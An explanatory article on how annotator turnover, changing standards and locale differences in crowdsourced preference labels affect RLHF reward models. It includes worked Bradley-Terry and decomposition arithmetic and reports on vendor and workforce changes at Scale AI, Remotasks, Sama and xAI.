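# Drift and locale variation in crowdsourced human feedback for language-model training

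## How annotators' judgements become a reward signal

Crowdsourced human feedback consists of judgements that paid annotators make about language models' answers, which developers use to train the models further. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or careful, so developers also collect many thousands of judgements about which of two answers is better. They buy these judgements from freelancers and labelling companies in many countries. Annotators come and go, and those who stay may start to judge differently; such changes over time are usually called "drift". Judgements may also differ by locale, meaning the annotator's country or region together with the language they work in. Drift and locale differences can both affect the finished model, because training converts the judgements into a numerical reward and then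 adjusts the model to score higher.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt, usually from the model in training or a close relative of it.
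2. An annotator reads both and records which one is better. This record is a preference label.
3. The developer uses the labels to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI followed these steps with summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries they paired came from the current model, the initial model, various baselines and the posters themselves. Their reward model was their existing summarization model with an added layer that outputs a single number. They sent comparisons to the annotators in large batches and trained each new reward model on all the labels gathered so far. The training set therefore combined judgements from the first and last weeks of the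 project, regardless of who had made them or what standard they had applied.

A label is only a choice, whereas a reward model has to output a score. The link between them is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

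P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Solving for the gap in reward gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 70% of annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 60% preference gives a gap of 0.41, and a 90% preference gives 2.20. Only the gaps are meaningful, since adding five points to every score would not change any probability. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

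Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each label the training loss is −ln sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 70 choose A. If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is −0.7 ln sigmoid(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − sigmoid(d)). Its slope is sigmoid(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 0.7, which gives d ≈ 0.85. If 100 other people judge the same pair and only 60 choose A, the best-fitting d drops to about 0.41, even though the answers are the same.

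Real datasets almost never have 100 labels on one pair, so the reward model has to generalise from many similar pairs, but its rewards depend in the same way on who did the judging. The percentage also doesn't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually unsure. Seventy people who firmly prefer A and thirty who firmly prefer B produce the same gap as a hundred people who each waver and pick A seven times in ten.

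In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the OpenAI work) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this could carry the model far from the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β ln(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

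They set β at 0.05 in their two main runs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the theoretical optimum under such a penalty as each answer's original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. With a reward gap of 0.85 and β at 0.05, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of more than 20 million. An actual training run may end far from this optimum, but a modest majority among annotators could still lead the model to give the preferred answer almost every time.

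Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the reward can be rewritten in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the labels. Unrepresentative or shifting labels are as much of a problem for DPO as for RLHF.

### Who does the labelling

Stiennon and colleagues hired their labelers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and through two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough, and fired the weakest performers as the project went on. They also ran a chat room and office hours for difficult cases.

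This selection affects what the labels mean. The team defined a good summary by its own judgement and hired labelers because it could not do all the comparisons itself. An annotator pool is the set of people whose judgements enter a dataset during a given period. The team picked and coached its pool to agree with the researchers, so the pool was not a sample of the public or of Reddit readers.

Before seeing the original post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Usually only one person judged each comparison, because the team wanted as many labels as possible for its money and time. About 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers. Most batches also repeated one type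 of comparison to check for drift.

Twenty-one labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. 45% were American and 30% Filipino, while South Africans, Serbians, Britons, Turks and Indians made up 5% each, or one person. About 62% were women, and around 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. The survey counts each respondent once, however many comparisons they made, so it doesn't show whose preferences dominated the 64,832 comparisons that the team released.

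A far larger pool stands behind a more recent dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, for about 40,000 comparisons. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for languages other than English. Scientific annotators needed a relevant degree and programming annotators needed work experience as software engineers. The mix of countries varied a great deal with the type of task:

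| Type of task | Largest groups of annotators |
|---|---|
| General | United States 57.3%, United Kingdom 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | United States 58.9%, United Kingdom 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Programming | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

A developer who bought more programming data on these terms would also be changing the nationality of the pool, quite possibly without meaning to.

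The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. In its system card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but the passage does not give their number or countries. In a separate notice on model training, Anthropic lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy among the criteria human reviewers use to evaluate several responses to a prompt. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information from "human trainers and researchers". The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the two companies' disclosures under that law and found that they gave general categories of data but named no specific datasets.

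Lambert, who has bought human feedback data, describes a typical smaller contract in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The contract is worth about $500,000, and the vendor delivers labels weekly over six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. The vendor manages the annotators and schedules them weeks or months ahead, across many customers, so the buyer has limited control over who is available when.

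### Measuring how far annotators agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. If two people judge 100 comparisons and choose the same answer in 72 of them, their raw agreement is 72%. Stiennon and colleagues report the same figure between labelers in their training data.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, however, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

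κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if they chose independently, each keeping their own overall rate of picking each option. If both pick the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 72% raw agreement gives κ = (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

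Correcting for chance agreement makes more difference when one label is rare. Say two annotators screen 100 answers for harmful content, and each flags 10, with only 2 in common. They agree on those 2 and on the 82 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 84%. But chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.11.

On a subset of the data where the OpenAI researchers had done the most labelling, labellers agreed with researchers 77% (±2) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4) of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. Taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise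 that averaging removes. But excluding the labellers with lower agreement did not improve the reward model, which suggests that carelessness alone does not explain their disagreement.

Agreement rates look similar in other preference datasets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) puts agreement at 63–73% across three well-known datasets, including the OpenAI summaries, and attributes most of the disagreement to genuine differences in individual preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues, however, that annotators' responses often express no real preference. An agreement rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, because firm but opposing preferences and guessing both lower it. Telling them apart would require giving the same person the same comparison again.

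Some papers report much higher figures, which need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890, using a weighted version that penalises a disagreement between two strong opposite preferences far more than one between two slight ones. They collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the comparison if even those three were too far apart. The 0.890 describes only the labels that remained, so it cannot be compared with the 0.44 calculated above. Most major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026).

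Close agreement among annotators also does not rule out drift, because a pool can agree closely on one answer in January and just as closely on a different one in June.

### Human labels beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Some tasks don't need an annotator because a program can check the answer. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code, and training can use the result as the reward. Developers can build preference pairs the same way, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows an instruction to write in lower case with one that does not. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, treats these verifiable rewards as the exception for domains with ground-truth answers and RLHF as the standard method elsewhere. Programs cannot check most of what people want from a story, an explanation or advice in this way.

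Developers can also use a language model instead of people to compare answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a written set of principles both to guide training and to judge outputs. Labels from an AI judge cost little, so developers can collect many more of them, but more labels do not remove the judge's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the AI judge's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability. If 70% of people prefer answer A and the AI judge picks it 85% of the time, the estimated reward gap is 1.73 instead of 0.85, and more AI labels would only make the estimate of 1.73 more precise.

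In practice, the size of such differences depends on the judge. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found high agreement between larger open models and human labels on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness data. The test treated human labels from existing datasets as ground truth, so high agreement means that the models matched particular pools of annotators at particular times. If those pools were unrepresentative, or if people's standards have since changed, an AI judge that matches them well will be off by the same amount.

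According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data, and the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. But Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models. In September 2026, preference selection was still the first task on Anthropic's list of crowd work.

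## What counts as drift

Suppose annotators prefer the more concise of two answers 65% of the time in one batch of labels and 53% in the next. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap in favour of the concise answer falls from 0.62 to 0.12. This might naturally be called drift, but people use the word loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and explains it only as "Labels change over time". Stiennon and colleagues used "labeler drift" more specifically to mean a gradual shift in the criteria labelers use, which could happen as the team hired new people and existing labelers gained experience.

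Even that definition combines two problems. If the 12-point fall came from new annotators, the developer could ask the vendor for the old mix. That would not help if long-serving annotators had changed their standards. If the answers had changed, there might be nothing to fix.

### Five reasons why labels change

| What differs between the batches | Example | Is it drift in the annotators? |
|---|---|---|
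| Different annotators | The vendor replaces part of its workforce | Yes: composition shift |
| Same annotators, new standards | Experienced annotators lose patience with long introductions | Yes: criteria drift |
| New instructions or interface | The guidelines now put accuracy above helpfulness | No |
| New material | The answers now come from a better model | No, although it may cause criteria drift |
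| Chance | A small batch happens to contain more votes for long answers | No |

Composition shift is a change in labels that arises because different people are annotating, even if no individual changes. Criteria drift is a change in the standards that the same annotators apply to the same material. To test for criteria drift, a developer would ask the original annotators to judge the old comparisons again under the old instructions. If their new answers differ from their old ones by more than their ordinary inconsistency, their criteria have drifted.

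In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of clinical exams, examiners scored video performances about 6% lower when the videos came late in their sequence than when they came early. Using identical performances ruled out the students as the cause of the difference.

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study in which nine expert users graded language-model outputs. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants required the names a model extracted from a text to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one exception, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

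*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of this is criteria drift and how much is a response to the particular outputs. Regrading the earlier outputs under the changed criteria would often settle this. Relaxing the proper-noun rule would turn some old fails into passes, so it is criteria drift. Adding a criterion for a fault that no earlier output contained would leave every old grade unchanged, so the cause would be the new outputs.

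New instructions can change labels just as much, even when the annotators' own views stay the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's early instruction-following models had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious labeler could therefore have chosen a helpful but partly wrong answer during training and rejected it during evaluation. The interface matters too, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* says that people often construct a preference on the spot from contextual cues. It also says that people interpret identical questions differently, so even if the wording stays fixed, new annotators may not understand the task as the old ones did.

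Chance is the easiest of the five to underestimate in small batches. With 50 independent labels in each batch, the standard error of the difference between 65% and 53% is about 10 points, so a 12-point fall could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 labels in each, the standard error is about 2 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. But labels from the same few annotators are not independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than these figures.

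Individual annotators can also be inconsistent without moving in any particular direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged examples of antithesis in research papers, with some items secretly repeated. One gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeats, and changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so there was almost no net shift. The other called 5.6% of one group of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, which looks more like a jump between labelling sessions than a gradual drift. Only two of this annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it, too few to show a new standard.

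### Splitting a change into composition and rate

If a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, some arithmetic shows how much of a change came from the mix of groups. The preference rate of a batch is a weighted average:

batch rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the labels × group's preference rate)

The change between two batches then splits exactly into two parts:

- composition part = sum over groups of (change in share × average of the group's two rates)
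- rate part = sum over groups of (average of the group's two shares × change in rate)

The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955. It can be used to measure, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different age structures (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). It needs only the shares and rates, so a developer could use it even if the vendor withheld individual annotators' records.

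The opening example could have arisen like this:

| | Share, first batch | Share, second batch | Prefers concise, first batch | Prefers concise, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 80% | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Group Y | 20% | 60% | 45% | 45% |

The first batch has a rate of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 45% = 65%, and the second has 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 45% = 53%. Group X's share fell by 40 percentage points at an average rate of 67.5%, which contributes −27 points. Group Y's share rose by 40 percentage points at an average rate of 45%, which contributes +18, so the composition part is −9 points. The rate part is −3 points, because group X's rate fell by 5 points at an average share of 60% and group Y's rate did not change. Of the 12-point drop, 9 points came from the mix of annotators and 3 from a change within group X.

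Using averages is a convention. If the first batch alone is the baseline, composition accounts for −10 points and rates for −4, with an interaction of +2 because the group whose rate fell also became smaller. The two-part version splits that interaction equally between composition and rates, which gives −9 and −3 again. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies the method to jobs, uses the three-part version for its main results and the two-part version as an alternative.

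The rate part is not a measure of criteria drift, because new instructions, new material, chance and turnover within a group can all change the group's rate. Suppose half of group X chose the concise answer 80% of the time and the other half chose it 60% of the time. If the first half shrank to a quarter of the group, X's rate would fall from 70% to 65% without anyone changing their mind. Finer groups would reveal this, but the method cannot treat people who worked on only one batch as their own groups, because they have no second rate to compare. The distinction matters because reweighting can undo a change in shares but not a change in standards.

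### When each round brings new answers

The material often changes because developers improve the model while they are collecting labels. Meta gathered preference data for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the language model starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Meta therefore collected labels on answers from the latest version before each new round of tuning.

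Over the 14 batches, annotators chose "significantly better" less often, and more often chose "negligibly better" or said they were unsure. Meta attributed this to two good answers being harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the better answer scores 2 points higher in an early round, annotators choose it 88% of the time. If both answers later improve but the gap shrinks to 0.5, the same annotators with the same standards choose the better one only 62% of the time.

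But over the same period, new annotators joined Meta's project and existing ones became familiar with the task. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, and the average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words). Better answers probably explain much of the trend, but we can't tell how much from the batch totals.

Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic met the same difficulty in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They updated the models in their labelling interface roughly once a week for about five weeks. Their final reward model predicted annotators' choices with 74% accuracy on data from the original model, 70% on data from a stage in which a reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, and 67% on data from the weekly updates. They concluded that better answers were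 harder to distinguish. They also noted that the pool of annotators had not been fixed and that its quality had probably improved, which on its own should have made the labels easier to predict, but they suspected that experienced workers might have steered towards more unusual conversations.

In one of the team's tests, the gaps between models were smaller than in its earlier work. The team said the main difference between the tests was a change in how the models generated answers (new material). It added that the gaps might also have shrunk because the crowdworkers were different people (composition shift) or had come to expect more after talking mostly to better models (criteria drift).

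Later projects also collected feedback in rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference labels. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at each round but used only the latest batches for DPO, so the two methods drew on labels from different periods. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving a chat model in a live product, reward models predicted later batches with only 50–60% accuracy. Adding newer data did not reduce accuracy on older batches, and the paper takes this as a sign that the labels had stayed consistent. This is evidence against a complete reversal of standards, but it does not test consistency directly, because a reward model could also fit both sets of labels by learning that they apply to different kinds of answers.

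Raw preference rates from different rounds therefore cannot show whether annotators have changed unless something else is held constant. To check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues repeated comparisons between summaries from their baseline model and human-written ones, and the preference rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. A change in the rate would have suggested that the labelers, rather than the newer models, were responsible, but it would not have shown whether the cause was new hires or changes in existing staff. In educational testing, *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* distinguishes "rater drift", a change in the people who mark a test, from "item drift", a change in how its questions function, for example because test-takers have already seen them.

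### Changes that developers may want to keep

Annotators may become stricter because models have improved. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models. It looked only at pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. The share also rose when each voter's votes were compared with that voter's earlier ones. This counts as criteria drift even if better models caused it, because the standard for old models changed.

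Voters wrote new prompts each time, and the log did not include the text of the prompts or answers, which limits the evidence. Controlling for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length, and for whether the conversation had several turns, lowered the rise only to 1.57 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so composition shift probably contributed. Yet across all models on the site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last. Better answers had roughly offset the stricter judging, so a stable total can hide considerable drift.

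The choice between the two answers was more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Stricter standards may therefore have little effect on simple preference labels but change what it means when an annotator marks an answer as acceptable.

Learning the guidelines is also criteria drift, but of a kind developers want. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers where they disagreed with one another to help them improve. If a labeler begins by rewarding lively summaries and learns to put accuracy first, the later labels are closer than the early ones to what the team wanted. Consistency can also be a fault. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, and a check for drift would not have flagged this.

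The hardest case is a real change in public opinion. If people became less willing to accept medical advice from a chatbot, and a representative pool of annotators changed with them, the same annotators would judge the same answers differently. This would be criteria drift, but the new labels would be accurate and the old ones out of date. Adjusting the new labels to match the old standard would train the model on opinions people no longer hold. However, the old standard may still be right if the aim is to apply a fixed safety rule. Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluation platforms report both a fixed-standard measure and a current one, but a developer training a model has to choose between the standards because the reward model is trained toward a single target.

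### Other meanings of "drift"

Researchers also say that a language model "drifts" when reinforcement learning moves it away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues measured this distance as KL divergence and used a penalty, weighted by β, to limit it. One model trained with a strong penalty (β = 0.35) ended at a distance of 1.8, while models trained with β = 0.05 ended between 14 and 19. A model can move this far even if every annotator's judgement stays the same.

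"Reward drift" has another meaning in work on diverse preferences. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) splits a reward model's score into a shared reward, which reflects preferences that people have in common, and a reward drift, which reflects the particular preferences in one dataset. This definition doesn't involve time, so labels collected in a single afternoon could produce a large reward drift.

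In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), "expert drift" means a change in how accurate a person is, often within one session. The paper uses data from 2,571 crowd workers who each classified 200 images. One worker improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The images have correct labels, so a drop in accuracy is clearly a drop in quality. Preference labels usually have no correct answer to check against, so it is harder to tell fatigue from a change of opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions might cause temporary changes of this kind in preference labels, as opposed to stable differences between annotators.

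Psychologists use drift-diffusion models to explain choices and response times. These models treat a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The "drift rate" is the average speed of this build-up, not a change in standards. With a drift rate v, noise of size s and boundaries at equal distances a from the start, the probability of choosing the favoured option is sigmoid(2va/s²). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2va/s² in place of the reward gap. An annotator with a high drift rate chooses quickly and consistently.

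## Changes in who does the annotating

Composition shift can happen without any decision by the developer. Annotators find other work and new ones sign up, a vendor loses a client, or a platform closes its accounts in a whole country. Journalists have documented several large changes of this kind since 2024, but they rarely report how much of the work was preference labelling, and they did not measure how the changes affected the labels.

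### Ordinary turnover

Amazon publishes no data on how the workforce of Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, changes over time. To measure this, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a five-cent survey on the site every 15 minutes for 28 months and collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers (*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, 2018). Each worker could answer only once every 30 days, so the researchers could see who came back.

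Their method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey. In June 2,828 did, and 593 of these (21%) had also answered in April. If April's respondents made up 21% of the whole population, there were about 13,400 workers. But the estimate grew when the two months were further apart, because some of the earlier respondents had left and could not reappear. The researchers allowed for this with a constant rate of departure:

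share of workers still on the platform after t days = e^(−λt)

They estimated a half-life of 404 days, which makes λ about 0.0017. At that rate, 93% of workers would remain after six weeks, the length of the labelling contract Lambert describes. After 14 weeks, about as long as Meta's collection for Llama 2, 85% would remain, and after a year 53%. New arrivals roughly replaced the people who left, so the turnover would not have shown in the headcount.

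Mechanical Turk is an open marketplace where people come and go as they like, so a labelling vendor's workforce may turn over faster or slower. Turnover also doesn't necessarily change the mix of people. CloudResearch's *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures*, based on the recruitment company's own data, describes the workers' demographics as remarkably stable, with a slow movement towards those of the general population. Newcomers cause composition shift only if they judge differently from the people they replace, which could happen even if their age and nationality were the same.

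Difallah and colleagues found that a small number of workers answered their survey repeatedly, while 88% took part less than a tenth of the time. After adjusting for this uneven participation, they estimated that there were at least 100,000 workers, with about 2,450 available at any given moment. If participation in a labelling project is similarly uneven, losing a few of its busiest annotators could change the data more than losing hundreds of occasional ones.

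The mix of annotators can change within a day. Americans made up about 45% of the survey's respondents at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight. A developer who released one batch of comparisons in the European morning and another in the American evening would get two different pools, even if nobody had joined or left the platform.

### Sudden arrivals

On 24 July 2021 a TikTok video recommended Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, as a way to earn extra money. *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021), Prolific's own account, reports about 30,000 new sign-ups, heavily skewed towards women in their twenties. The female share of participants rose to about three-quarters in early August, then fell to somewhat above 60%, according to the science-news site IFLScience, which also cites a count of 4,600 disrupted studies. The episode affected research studies rather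 than preference labelling, but it shows how fast an open participant pool can change.

Prolific credited its fees back to researchers whose studies had fewer than 25% men. It also let researchers exclude participants who had joined after the video. Charalambides pointed out that this filter also selects for participants with more experience of taking part in studies.

The effect of such an influx on preference labels depends on how differently the groups judge. With two groups, the change in the overall preference rate due to composition is the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' rates. Suppose women's share of a pool rises by 25 percentage points. If women choose the concise answer 10 points more often than men, the overall rate for the batch rises by 2.5 points, and if both groups choose it equally often, the rate does not change. A large demographic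 change may therefore leave most labels unchanged but matter a great deal on the few subjects where the groups disagree.

An influx of workers can also be temporary. The American share of Mechanical Turk workers dropped sharply around May 2016, which Difallah and colleagues attribute to Amazon lifting its 2012 restrictions on sign-ups from abroad. The international share then gradually fell back towards its April 2016 level. Anyone who compared the pool before the change with the pool a year or so later would have missed most of the shift.

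Labelling projects can grow just as abruptly. A communications specialist told the Turkish news site Bianet in 2026 that the workforce on her project for a leading AI laboratory had tripled soon after she started. If everyone on such a project did the same amount of work, the newcomers would supply two-thirds of the labels. Her hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks, so the original workers may have supplied less than a third.

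At about the same time, the client cut the time allowed for each task and the guidelines were changing. Any difference in the labels could have come from the new annotators, the shorter time or the changing guidelines. Bianet describes the work on such platforms as writing prompts, evaluating models' reasoning and grading their outputs. This is close to preference labelling, but Bianet does not specify what this project collected.

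### Changes of vendor and country

In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI, which had supplied annotators for most of HelpSteer3-Preference and some of those for OpenAI's summarization work. Meta's rivals worried that it could now learn about their research through the data they sent to Scale for labelling. According to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, but was talking to other vendors. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Handshake, a competitor of Scale, reported that demand for its services had tripled overnight.

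Several longtime customers stopped working with Scale, as Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reported the following year. OpenAI also left, but *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that it had been winding down the work since before the deal because it wanted more specialised data, and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of the data it used.

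Reuters describes the product as human-labelled data for training models after their initial stage. That category includes both preference labels and model answers written by experts, and the reports do not separate the two or give the number of annotators who changed. A new vendor might bring in an entirely new workforce, or some freelancers might work for both vendors and continue with the same client under the new contract. The client might not notice the overlap, since the same person would have a different account with each vendor.

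A client with several vendors also changes its mix of annotators when it sends more comparisons to one vendor and fewer to another, even if it keeps every vendor and none of them hires or dismisses anybody. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) summarises an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, which found that five large technology companies used at least 30 data-work platforms between them. Amazon alone used 18. Companies with several contracts can shop around for the best deal.

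Workers in Kenya have been through two such breaks. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale, closed to them. Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, quotes an email that ended operations "effective March 8, 2024" and removed the recipient from their current project without giving a specific reason. The technology journalist Jon Gold, citing a report by the news site Rest of World, writes that Remotasks also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, reports that Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries.

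Some of those workers may have been labelling preferences, but the evidence is indirect. Scale AI wrote in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that Remotasks supported its data annotation and that its contractors around the world supported RLHF. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, lists copywriting, media labelling and AI model training among the tasks, while Gold mentions lidar data from cars. Losing Kenyan annotators on a driverless-car project would not affect a chatbot's reward model.

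The second break came in April 2026, when the outsourcing company Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi. Meta had ended a major contract there, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Much of Sama's work for Meta was data annotation, and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) links it to Meta's AI-enabled glasses. Workers reviewed and labelled footage from the glasses. None of this coverage identifies the work as preference labelling, so it is not evidence that Meta's chatbots lost part of their annotator pool.

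The Sama case shows why a layoff date can be a poor guide to when an annotator pool changed. A Sama worker told Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day in February when a Swedish newspaper published an exposé about the glasses. The layoffs followed on 16 April. If her account is right, labeling by at least part of the workforce was interrupted weeks before the public announcement.

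The cause is also in dispute. Meta told the BBC that Sama did not meet its standards, while Sama said nobody had notified it of any failure, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was closing altogether seven months after the layoffs. Its remaining clients will need another source for any further annotation.

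### From generalists to specialists

Other changes are deliberate. As models improved, developers started seeking people who could judge a medical explanation or a piece of financial analysis. Metz reports that Scale began with large numbers of contractors doing basic labelling of text and images, then gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. One annotation from such a specialist could cost up to $100 in 2025, according to Reuters. Mercor, a newer company that recruits experts for AI developers, had annualised revenue of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to Bianet.

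xAI made the switch unusually fast. It added about 700 people to its annotation team between February and September 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). On 12 September it told at least 500 workers by email that it was reducing its team of general "AI tutors", and the next day it announced that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine. The tutors categorised and contextualised data used to train the Grok chatbot, as Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* describes it. That description could include preference labels, but it doesn't establish how many the dismissed generalists had produced.

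The specialist team has not been stable either. In early 2026 xAI was recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, but by June it had paused this hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, a longer Spanish version of the story, reports a further round of layoffs in March. The head of the medicine, law and science teams left in April, and the head of the finance team also left. Changes in supervisors could alter the instructions annotators receive as well as the pool of annotators.

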